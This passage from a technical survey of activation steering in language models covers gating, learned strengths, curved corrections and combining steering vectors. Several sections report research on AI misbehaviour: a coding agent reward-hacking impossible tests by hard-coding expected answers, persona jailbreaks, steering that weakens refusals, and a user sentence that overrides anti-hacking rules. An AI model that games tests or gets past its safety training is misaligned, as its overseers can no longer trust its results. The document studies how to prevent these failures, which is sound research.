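Better examples won't help if the same process in the model produces both behaviours. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that yielding to unsupported pressure and revising an answer in response to evidence depended on overlapping components of the model, and that their steering directions were aligned. Suppressing one often suppressed the other, though the overlap varied between models and datasets.

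If two failures share a cause, orthogonalising can remove the part of the vector that corrects them. In the example with shared and separate parts, Gram–Schmidt leaves u₂ with a fraction 1 − c of its shared part, which is 54% at a cosine of 0.46 and 13% at 0.87, the value for power-seeking and coordination. At 0.87, the remaining vector is mostly the difference between the two failures, although a single push along the shared part could have corrected both.

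The direction of a failure, u₁, may instead overlap with the direction of a behaviour worth keeping, u₂. If the cosine between them is c, moving 1 unit along u₁ without moving along u₂ requires a movement of length 1/√(1 − c²). This length is 1.1 at a cosine of 0.46, 2.0 at 0.87 and 7.1 at 0.99. The cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement is 0.99 in the early layers of Qwen3 30B, but the two are nearly perpendicular in later layers, where the extra distance is negligible. Choosing a different layer may therefore help more than orthogonalising.

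Interference can also affect behaviours that nobody meant to steer. Buchan cites a paper in which Li and colleagues found that vectors for apparently harmless behaviours changed the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted the size of the change.

### One rotation for several behaviours

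Ghasemi and colleagues replace addition with rotation, which changes a state's direction but not its length. For each behaviour, they take the plane formed by its difference-of-means vector and the main direction in which the paired differences otherwise vary. They merge these planes into one joint space and make a single rotation there. At every layer, for each token of the response, ORBIT

1. measures the state's component along each behaviour's vector,
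2. gives a behaviour no weight if its component is already positive, and otherwise a weight equal to the component's size,
3. adds up the vectors with these weights to get a target direction,
4. turns the part of the state inside the joint space to point that way, leaving the rest unchanged.

With two perpendicular vectors, a state at (−3, −1) moves to (3, 1). A state at (−0.3, −0.1) moves only to (0.3, 0.1), so ORBIT can also add a "boost", which pushes the state further along the vectors that received a weight.

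The researchers tested five tones and five traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. A language model rated how strongly each response showed the target behaviours, from 0 to 10. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Behaviours steered together | No steering | Sum of vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Three tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |
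| Two traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| Three traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |

ORBIT clearly did better than the sum of vectors on traits, with similar coherence. For three tones, the sum scored slightly higher in two of the three models.

The joint space seems to help with some pairs. In Llama 3.2 3B, rotating separately for empathy and sycophancy left sycophancy at about 2, its unsteered level, while ORBIT raised it to 3.44. But the joint space made little difference for concise and expert, the conflicting pair in the opening example, where ORBIT averaged 7.03 and the best separate rotation averaged 6.91. The boost, which is an addition, accounted for more than half of the improvement on pairs of traits in Qwen2.5 7B. The unsteered model scored about 1.7, rotation alone 2.43, and rotation with the standard boost 3.51.

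Inducing a trait is easier to judge than removing a failure, because the judge only has to find more of the trait, while a correction for hallucination must also leave true answers unchanged. The main test of suppression made Llama 3.2 3B more casual (from 1.50 to 8.19) and less expert (from 7.31 to 1.41), while coherence fell from 95 to 84. These tones are nearly opposites, so they are an easy pair to change together. The test also did not include plain addition.

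ORBIT suppresses a behaviour by reversing the behaviour's vector, so any state with a positive component along the original vector counts as failing. Like ablation, it therefore uses zero as its reference point, and it will also turn around healthy states that have a positive component.

### Following the gradient of one classifier

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which trains one small neural network to score a hidden state for every behaviour. To steer, the method takes the average score of the wanted behaviours minus that of the unwanted ones, and moves the state a step along the gradient, the direction in which this difference rises fastest. Because the network is nonlinear, this direction can vary from state to state, whereas a linear classifier would give the same fixed vector for all of them.

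One step of K-Steering is still a sum of vectors, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The vectors for two behaviours can therefore cancel out, as u₁ and u₂ did. The classifier may reduce this conflict because it learns to distinguish the behaviours. With several smaller steps, the method can also recompute the gradient after each one.

Oozeer and colleagues tested six tones and ten debating styles, and measured success as the increase in the probability that a second classifier gave to the target behaviours. For single behaviours, K-Steering raised this probability by 0.17 to 0.56, compared with 0.02 to 0.43 for difference-of-means vectors. For three at once, the increases were only 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.00 to 0.08. The second classifier had the same design as the one used for steering, which may have favoured K-Steering. A language model's judgements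 of the actual text matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases, although the researchers had picked the 15 with the largest differences. With three behaviours, the language model rated the averaged vectors higher in 3 of 5 cases.

K-Steering may work better than its poor results in the ORBIT experiments suggest, because Ghasemi and colleagues used a smaller classifier and trained it for 5 passes over the data instead of 30.

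Oozeer and colleagues also tested removal, by reversing the state's component along the gradient for an unwanted style. This worked better than ablating the difference-of-means vector for 6 of 10 debating styles but none of the 6 tones. Reversing a component is a stronger edit than deleting it, so the comparison may favour K-Steering. Each test removed only one behaviour, so the results don't show whether the method can remove several failures together.

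## When should a correction switch on, and how strongly?

Corrections interfere less with one another if each acts only where the model needs it. Many failures also appear only in certain situations. For example, a coding model may cheat on its tests only when it can't pass them honestly. If the failure has the same direction wherever it appears, a researcher can keep one fixed vector and change only when and how strongly to apply it.

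### Three ways to vary the strength

Let r̂ again be the failure direction scaled to length one, and x a hidden state.

- A threshold gate applies the full correction when a detector's score s(x) exceeds a threshold θ: x becomes x − αr̂ if s(x) > θ, and otherwise stays the same.
- A computed strength depends on the state itself: x becomes x − (w · x + b) r̂, where w is a vector and b a number.
- A cap removes only the part of the state's component above a limit τ: x becomes x − max(0, x · r̂ − τ) r̂.

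All three edits move states along a single line, but they need not be affine. An affine map sends the midpoint of two states to the midpoint of their results. The table checks this for states at 0, 4 and 8 along r̂, using invented settings. If an edit is affine, its result for 4 must equal the number in the last column.

| Edit | State at 0 | State at 4 | State at 8 | Midpoint of the results for 0 and 8 |
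|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: subtract 5 above 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Computed strength: half the component, minus 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| The same, but never below zero | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cap at 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The gate and the cap are nonlinear. A computed strength is nonlinear only if it has a bend, such as a rule that it can't go below zero. Without a bend, it is another affine map. The affine edit of Marshall and colleagues is the special case in which w equals r̂ and b sets the reference point.

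The gate also has a jump at its threshold, so in the table the state that starts at 4 ends with more of the failure than the one that starts at 8. A cap has no jump, and it leaves healthy states below the limit unchanged, whereas the affine edit raises them to the contrast set's average.

A cap uses r̂ both to detect the failure and to correct it, which works only if one direction suits both. Torop and colleagues found reversed vectors, which detect a concept but weaken it when added. A cap that used such a vector would make the failure worse whenever it acted. A threshold gate can avoid this by using one vector to detect the failure and another to correct it.

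### A detector in front of the vector

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) add a refusal vector only when a prompt looks harmful enough to cross a threshold, because adding it to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Their method, CAST, detects harmful prompts with a second vector, called the condition vector. To compute it, they took 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless instructions, and found the direction along which the combined set varied most.

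The gate's score is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and its projection onto the condition vector. This equals the absolute value of the cosine between the state and the condition vector, though in practice the researchers first pass the projection through a function that squashes large values. A grid search picks the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below the threshold. Once open, the gate stays open for the rest of the response.

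If the failure is rare, even an accurate detector can trigger most of its interventions on harmless requests. Suppose that 5% of requests lead to the failure, and that the gate opens for 90% of these and for 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 requests, the gate opens for 45 of the 50 that lead to the failure and for 95 of the 950 that don't, so 68% of the 140 interventions are mistaken. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, only 10% of interventions would be mistaken, which would hide the problem. At the real failure rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 4.7% for mistakes to make up less than half of the interventions.

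Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a gate checks every token and stays open once triggered. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, it would open in 63% of harmless 1,000-token responses, assuming independent errors.

Still, the gate in the example leaves 855 harmless requests unchanged that an ungated vector would alter. At the same strength, a gate can't affect any request that the ungated vector would leave alone. But the gate misses five failures, and a researcher using it may be tempted to choose a higher strength, which does more damage at each false alarm.

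The example assumes that error rates stay the same on new inputs, where detectors often fail. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that every model it tested with CAST had 0% accuracy on two sets of maths problems, MATH and GSM8K. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems scored on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. One possible reason is that the detector learned to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions, and maths problems resemble neither.

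A stricter threshold for switching on a correction reduces false alarms but misses more failures. In toxicity experiments with CAST, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* found that a restrictive gate limited how much toxicity the steering could remove. Raising the strength didn't help, because the gate stayed closed for most prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the gate left the model's abilities intact, but little toxicity was removed. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it lowered MMLU scores and made the text less natural.

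Harmless inputs that resemble the failure are another hard case. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 harmful requests that particular models had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or key words. They tested four methods for making a model refuse, including CAST and two others that adapt their strength to the input. Methods that blocked the harmful variants well could also make the model refuse many of the harmless prompts, even when its MMLU score barely changed. A general exam like MMLU contains few questions that look like a request for a weapon, so it can't reveal these false alarms.

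### Learning the strength for each token

Most researchers still choose a constant strength by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proposes finding the largest strength at which the model still works, then picking the most effective strength below it that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. It leaves prompt-dependent rules for future work.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, learn such a rule by copying what a written instruction does inside the model. Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), works as follows:

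1. Give the model a question together with an instruction to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and keep the responses that show it and make sense.
2. Run the same response through the model again without the instruction. The difference between the two hidden states at each token is what the instruction contributed there.
3. Fit a vector z and a strength function that reproduce these differences from the uninstructed state: x becomes x + α · max(0, w · x + b) z.
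4. Adjust z, w and b to reduce the squared distance from the instructed hidden states, at the steered layer and at all later ones.

The instruction had a large effect on some tokens and almost none on others, unlike a fixed vector added equally to every token. The strength function learns which tokens need steering. After training, the model no longer needs the instruction.

At a single layer, PSR induced traits better than a constant strength. With steering at every layer, constant strengths trained to copy the instruction's effect did almost as well, apparently because later layers moved the effect to the right tokens. PSR was also limited by its use of a single direction. For several kinds of formatting instruction, training barely brought the steered states closer to the instructed ones.

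*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler, linear strength, w · x + b, learned separately for each layer. The direction is fixed and comes from a probe, and the strengths are trained on ten examples of the desired output. The table shows average accuracy over 11 tasks, such as reasoning step by step, answering in C++ and avoiding repetition. The separate detector comes from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*.

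| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe | Constant | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| From a probe | Set by a separate detector | 67.7% | 75.4% |
| From a probe | Learned | 86.5% | 83.6% |
| Random | Constant | 32.0% | 24.7% |
| Random | Learned | 72.4% | 63.1% |

Learned strengths improved most on a constant strength in complex tasks. On average across four models, they added 34 points for step-by-step reasoning but only 1.5 for positive sentiment, and results for ornate vocabulary got slightly worse. Part of the gain may come from letting the strength differ between layers, since the constant strength was the same at every layer.

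The separate detector added little, which shows that recognising a situation and choosing a good steering strength are different tasks. But every prompt in the test called for steering, so the detector had no harmless cases to exclude, and it could still help with rare failures.

The success of a correction with learned strengths is weak evidence that its direction represents the behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the learned strengths contain about 131,000 numbers, enough to store a good deal of information about the task on their own. In Qwen, a random vector with learned strengths even beat the probe's vector with a constant strength.

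### Strengths that adapt to other corrections

The same kind of strength can reduce interference between corrections. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) steered nine models towards one of nine languages and one of 14 behaviours at the same time. They call the learned strengths gates, although these can vary continuously instead of switching on and off. A penalty during training keeps the gates near the best constant strength, which stops them shrinking to zero.

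A gate trained alone receives hidden states unlike those in its training once another correction is active, so Gurgurov and colleagues retrained the gates for each pair with both corrections switched on. The scores below, out of 100, combine success at both goals with the relevance of the answer.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
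| Second gate trained with the first one active | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Written instruction | 72.4 |

Joint training accounts for more of the improvement than making the strengths depend on the state. Jointly trained gates also preserved more knowledge than constant strengths. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning tests was 70.7% without steering, 41.6% with two constant corrections and 63.9% with two jointly trained gates. The gates also worked in six languages absent from their training. But each new combination of corrections needs its own training, so the experiment doesn't show that a gate can work with a correction it wasn't trained on.

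### MetaSteer: a fixed change with a variable effect

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, let the direction of the correction vary as well. They make a small change to the weights of the attention layers, which decide how much information each token takes from the others. For every pair of tokens, an attention head multiplies a query vector q from one token by a key vector k from the other. If MetaSteer changes these by Δq and Δk, the score for the pair changes by

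(q · Δk + Δq · k + Δq · Δk) / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. Since q, k and their changes all depend on the tokens, one fixed change to the weights has a different effect in each context. MetaSteer also changes the information that the tokens pass on. It doesn't generate a new vector for each input, and is closer to light fine-tuning than to a gate.

MetaSteer is trained once per model on pairs of better and worse responses for many concepts. The model then receives a concept along with the user's request, and this concept need not have appeared in training. On AxBench, a test of steering towards given concepts, MetaSteer scored higher than a written instruction in all six models, for example 1.55 against 1.32 out of 2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

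Jafari and colleagues compared the average movement for each of 150 concepts with the difference-of-means vector. The two agreed more for broad changes, such as a switch of language or output format, than for the framing of an argument. Weaker agreement suggests that the difference-of-means vector misses something, but another fixed vector might still do better. MetaSteer's flexibility is also a risk, because it sometimes weakened the model's refusals with harmful concepts.

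### Limiting how far a state can drift

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced activation capping to stop models from slipping out of their role as a helpful assistant. Their axis runs from the average hidden state during role play to the average state in the default role. They set a floor on this axis, because low values are the problem, and raise any state that falls below it.

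The floor is set at the 25th percentile of a large mix of default and role-play responses, which is roughly the average for ordinary assistant responses. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, the floor alters about half of them. That many false alarms would make a threshold gate useless, but they do less harm with a floor because it moves a state that is slightly too low by only a small amount.

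In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, floors at 8 and 16 neighbouring layers respectively reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using these same evaluations, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

### Reward hacking: capping against addition

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to stop it in Qwen3.5 27B while the model worked as a coding agent for up to 120 turns. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, which corrupts the tests of programming problems so that no correct program can pass. The model can submit an honest program that fails, or cheat, for example by writing the expected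 answers into the code.

The researchers had 103 transcripts, 42 of which contained a successful hack. They used 24 of those 42 to fit vectors and 8 to choose the layer and other settings. A language model labelled sentences in which the agent planned a hack or declined to hack. For each kind of sentence, the researchers computed the average difference from the rest of the same transcript. They then scaled both vectors to length one and subtracted the "decline" vector from the "hack" vector. Both kinds of sentence often come just before the agent acts, and the subtraction cancels what the two vectors have in common.

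The transcripts also support using a cap. The highest value along the vector in the tokens before an action predicted a hack better than the average did, so hacks seem to follow short spikes, which a cap cuts off.

The final test used 30 tasks, each run twice, and ten of the tasks had led to hacks before. The last column shows how often the model solved the original tasks, which have correct tests. The optimised vector was trained to make the hacking sentences less likely and honest alternatives more likely.

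| Correction | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Addition, strength −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Addition, strength −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Addition, strength −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, addition | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written rules against hacking | 2% | 78% | 77% |

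Both methods nearly eliminated hacking. With 60 runs per setting, the last column is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so it shows no clear loss of ability and no clear difference between capping and addition. Meek and colleagues report that capping changes the hidden states less, but this did not measurably improve the work itself.

Less hacking also didn't always mean more honest submissions. With the cap at −8, a quarter of the runs ended in neither a hack nor an honest submission, compared with 13% without steering and 10% with addition at −4. This cap and addition at −2 both had 3% of runs end in a hack. Addition had more honest submissions, 80% compared with 72% for the cap, but that difference is within the uncertainty too.

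Some of the vector's effect may also come from making the agent give up sooner. In sentences where the agent declines to hack, it often says that it will submit its failing program and stop. Meek and colleagues found that moving away from hacking also moved states slightly towards being about to act. Success on solvable tasks stayed steady, which suggests that giving up sooner didn't do much harm.

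Written rules worked about as well as steering and took less effort. But they lost most of their benefit when the user added one sentence telling the agent to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. The experiment didn't give that sentence to a steered model, so it doesn't show whether steering would hold up better.

### Does the generalisation problem move to the detector?

Meek and colleagues then tested the corrections on 309 requests from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of ordinary-language tasks that give the model a chance to exploit the grading method.

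| Correction | Hacked | Honest and complete | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Difference vector, addition at −24 | 28% | 72% | 1% |
| Optimised vector, addition | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| Optimised vector with new target sentences, cap | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| Optimised vector with new target sentences, addition | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The difference vector still helped, but at a strength of −24 rather than the −2 to −8 used in the coding tasks. The hidden states had a different distribution, and the researchers chose new strengths and thresholds using 91 other requests from the same dataset. The best vector also needed new target sentences, because these tasks involve no code to submit. So the direction transferred in part, but the settings for when and how strongly to apply it did not.

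In another test, the steered model wrote short stories in which a character had a reason to lie. Adding the hacking vector at strength 16 raised the share of lies from 33% to 56%, but subtracting it lowered the share only to 27%. In one of the six stories, subtracting it raised the number of lies from 14 to 18 in 20 attempts.

A threshold set in one language can also fail in others. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed Lu and colleagues' axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3 32B. English was the only language in which the model's average default state lay above the floor set with English data. In the other 30, the floor would alter ordinary assistant behaviour, most of all in languages with little text on the web.

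The axis also varied by language. Its cosine similarity to the English axis was 0.38 in Swahili and 0.91 in Spanish. Yet steering along the English axis worked nearly as well as steering along a language's own axis. Across the strengths that pushed the model away from its assistant role, the rates of harmful help differed by only 2.1 percentage points on average. Yoo and colleagues didn't generate responses with the floor in place, so its effect in other languages is unknown, and pushing those states towards the assistant end might even make the model safer.

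Adding a gate therefore moves part of the generalisation problem from the vector to the detector, and the threshold can fail even where the direction still works. The gate does make the problem easier to measure, because a researcher can check for false alarms in a new language or task by running harmless inputs through the model and counting how often the gate opens. Missed failures are harder to measure because this requires new examples of the failure, which are scarce when the failure is rare.

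## Does the correction need to follow a curve?

A gate or a learned strength changes how far a hidden state moves, but the state still moves along one fixed direction. If a model's states lie on a curve, a straight push can take them off it, and a push that suits one point on the curve can be wrong at another.

The straight line between two points a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 1 passes inside the circle, and its midpoint is 0.71 from the centre. If all the model's states lie on the circle, later layers have never received a state from inside it and may respond unpredictably. The line passes closer to the centre when the points are further apart, as the table shows for the seven days of the week, spaced evenly around the circle.

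| Days apart | Distance of the midpoint from the centre | Length along the circle divided by straight length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.38 |

The line still ends on the circle. When a correction acts at one layer, later layers receive only the final state, so two edits that end at the same point have the same effect regardless of the path between. The path matters only if the correction stops partway, which may happen when a user lowers the steering strength to limit side effects.

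Even at full strength, a vector's effect depends on the state it is added to. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday's state puts it 1.76 from the centre and turns it 18 degrees back towards Wednesday. If every day needs to move one step forwards, the seven displacements cancel, and the difference-of-means vector is zero. A rotation by one-seventh of a turn corrects all seven days, and a rotation is a linear map, so curved data doesn't always need a nonlinear correction.

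### Days, months, letters and ages

Engels and colleagues (2024) reported the circle of weekdays. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such curves affect what a model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the corresponding averages of the model's output probabilities. Months also formed a loop, while letters and ages formed open curves.

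The researchers then steered from one average to another by replacing the hidden state with each of 50 points along a path in turn. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some cases, near the middle of the path, unrelated tokens became more likely than any correct category.

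The first two columns of numbers below show how well two measures of distance between hidden states correlate with distance along the output curve. The last two show how far the steered outputs were from that curve.

| Concept | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight distance | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
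| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the reverse test, choosing a smooth sequence of outputs and searching for hidden states that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve of hidden states more closely than straight lines did. For days, the R² was 0.77 for the paths and 0.42 for straight lines, where 1 would be a perfect match. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

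Since both paths have the same endpoints, this experiment isolates the effect of the route. But the curve passes through the averages for the intermediate days, which should produce natural outputs almost by construction. A chain of short straight steps between neighbouring days would have much the same advantage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the path should pass through intermediate states than that it should curve smoothly.

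The concepts also have a known order, which failures such as hallucination may lack. Someone correcting a false answer has no use for an answer halfway between the false one and the true one. Wurgaft and colleagues found similar results for positions on a grid that the model learned from its prompt and for a small video model of a car on a hill, but these concepts also have a natural geometry.

### Extending a curve past its examples

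In image generation, users often want the intermediate states. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) studied FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models, in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. For each concept, they wrote five ordered descriptions, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated all five images from the same initial noise. They measured how much of each intermediate change lay off the line between the two extremes, on a scale from 0 (on the line) to 1 (at a right angle to it). Every intermediate level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

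Their method, KANSteer, learns two functions. One, e, assigns each activation a position on the curve, and the other, γ, turns a position back into a point in activation space. The edit moves the position by α:

x becomes x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If γ is a straight line, the difference is the same for every x, and the method reduces to adding a fixed vector.

To test extrapolation, Butt and colleagues fitted a curve and a line to the first three levels of each concept and then steered across all five. The table compares this with fitting on all five levels. The first measure is how well the change in the image matches the change in the description. The second, FID, is the statistical distance between the steered images and images the model generates when prompted directly.

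| | Line, fitted to 5 levels | Curve, fitted to 5 levels | Line, fitted to 3 levels | Curve, fitted to 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the description (higher is better) | 0.108 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| FID (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

The curve beat the line in both cases, but when two levels were withheld from fitting, its match with the descriptions fell by about a third and its FID more than doubled. A curve fitted to three levels matched the descriptions about as well as a line fitted to all five, but its images were less realistic. These averages include the three levels used for fitting, so performance on the two withheld levels is probably worse. Both methods also had some information about the withheld levels, because the researchers chose a separate strength for each level by comparing images with its description.

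The success beyond the fitted range is also weak evidence that the curve keeps its shape there, because the path continues in a straight line outside that range. The flexible part of γ vanishes and each coordinate becomes a fixed multiple of the same smooth function, so all coordinates change in proportion. The result shows that, at least for these visual concepts, fitting a curve can give a better direction in which to extend the path than fitting a line.

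### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied a curved correction to behaviours closer to the failures discussed here, including power-seeking. Their method uses kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions along which data varies most. The polynomial kernel version does the same after adding products of coordinates, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, so that a straight line in the new space can correspond to a curve in the original one. It never writes out the full list of products, because it needs only the similarity between pairs of states,

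k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)ᵖ,

where p is 2 or 3 and γ is now a constant. The correction has six steps:

1. Fit the new space to examples with and without the behaviour, and keep its 20 main coordinates.
2. Compute the mean of each set in these coordinates, and scale the difference between the means to length one. Call the result ẑ.
3. Convert the current hidden state x into the new coordinates, φ(x).
4. Convert φ(x) back and subtract the result from x. This leaves a residual, the part of x that the 20 coordinates fail to capture.
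5. Move to φ(x) + αẑ and convert this point back into a hidden state.
6. Add the residual.

With φ⁻¹ for the conversion back, the result is

x becomes x + φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αẑ) − φ⁻¹(φ(x)).

As in the KANSteer edit, a constant step in the new coordinates becomes a push that varies with the hidden state. The conversion back is approximate because most points in the new space don't correspond exactly to any hidden state. One version averages the training activations, giving more weight to those nearby in the new coordinates, and another uses a form of regression.

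### Does the distance ratio show curvature?

To justify a curved method, Raval and colleagues tried to measure how far activation space is from flat. They trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and reconstruct it. For each behaviour, they took 500 random pairs of activations and found the shortest path between the two codes under a learned measure of distance. They divided the length of this path by the straight-line distance, a ratio they argue should be close to 1 in flat space. Many ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between behaviours.

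But the two distances have different units, because the learned measure is how far the reconstructed activation moves, while the straight distance is how far the code moves. If the network reconstructs each activation as ten times its code, the ratio is 10 everywhere, although the space is flat. If it stretches one axis of the code more than another, the ratio even varies between pairs. A ratio above 1 can therefore result from scale alone. Dividing by the straight distance between the reconstructed activations would avoid this, as in the table for the days of the week, where a full circle can never give a ratio above 1.57.

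The researchers also tested the method on artificial data with known curvature. They placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere, mapped the points into 512 dimensions, and varied the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20. Curved and straight steering performed similarly when κ was below 2. When κ was above 10, curved steering left the points about three times closer to the surface than straight steering did. Across all conditions, curved steering came at least as close to the target class as straight steering in 72.9% of cases.

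This test varied size along with curvature. The sphere's radius was 10/κ, so it shrank from 100 to 0.5 as κ increased, while the range of steering strengths stayed the same. A straight step that was small relative to the largest sphere was therefore very large relative to the smallest, and it would also overshoot a flat patch that shrank by the same factor. The measure of staying on the surface may also favour Curveball, because it depends on the distance to nearby training points and Curveball converts back by averaging those same points.

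### Results on two small models

Raval and colleagues compared Curveball with a difference-of-means vector scaled to length one. The figures for the first four behaviours below are the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the matching multiple-choice answer. The figures for the other four are the increase in a language model's rating, out of 100, of the trait in open-ended answers.

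| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, vector | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Phi 3.5 mini, vector | Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
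| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball had a larger effect than the plain vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On open-ended answers, the plain vector did better in three of four comparisons in Llama, by almost 60 points for rudeness, and in one of four in Phi. This is a substantial limitation because open-ended answers are closer to ordinary use.

The multiple-choice results in Phi also raise doubts about the baseline. The vector moved no behaviour by more than 3 points, yet the same kind of vector changed open-ended traits in the same model by 61 to 90. The baseline vector may have been too weak for the multiple-choice questions. Equal values of α don't make the comparison fair, because one unit in the kernel's coordinates can move a hidden state much further than one unit along a vector. The table also leaves out text quality, so it is not a matched-effect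 comparison. All the tests induced a behaviour rather than removing a failure.

### Many small steps along a classifier's gradient

A method can learn a field of directions instead of fitting one curve. The field assigns a direction to every point in activation space. ODESteer, a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues, derives its field from a classifier. According to *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, ODESteer computes a compressed set of products of the state's coordinates and trains a logistic classifier on them to distinguish healthy from failing states. Up to a constant, the classifier's score estimates the log density ratio, which is the logarithm of how common a state is in the contrast set relative to the failure set.

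At each step, ODESteer moves the state a fixed distance along the score's gradient and then recomputes the gradient, much as K-Steering does when it takes several steps. The method is named after the ordinary differential equation (ODE) that these small steps approximate.

The gradient doesn't necessarily lead to a typical healthy state. In the earlier transport example, failing states have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while healthy ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The gradient of the log density ratio at x is

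−(x − 1) + (x − 5)/4 = −0.75x − 0.25,

which is zero at −0.33. If a correction follows this gradient for long enough, it carries every state past the healthy mean, to the point where healthy states most outnumber failing ones in relative terms. The user therefore still has to choose when to stop.

### COBRAS: a bridge on a sphere

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* introduces COBRAS, a method that treats hidden states as points on a sphere. This is a reasonable approximation in the four models tested, because the standard deviation of the states' lengths was 2.5 to 7.3% of the mean. COBRAS changes a state's direction and then restores its original length.

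The bridge in the name is a Schrödinger bridge. Imagine particles that start out distributed like the failing states and wander at random. Among all random processes that would leave them distributed like the healthy states, the bridge is the one closest to pure random wandering. In practice, COBRAS computes a table of weights linking failing and healthy examples, with more weight on pairs that are close together. It then steers as follows:

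1. From the current state, find the direction and distance along the sphere to every example.
2. Average the directions to the healthy examples, using weights from the bridge and from how near each example is. Do the same for the failing examples.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, so that healthy examples attract the state and failing ones repel it.
4. Take a short step in the resulting direction, and repeat from the new position, ten times by default.

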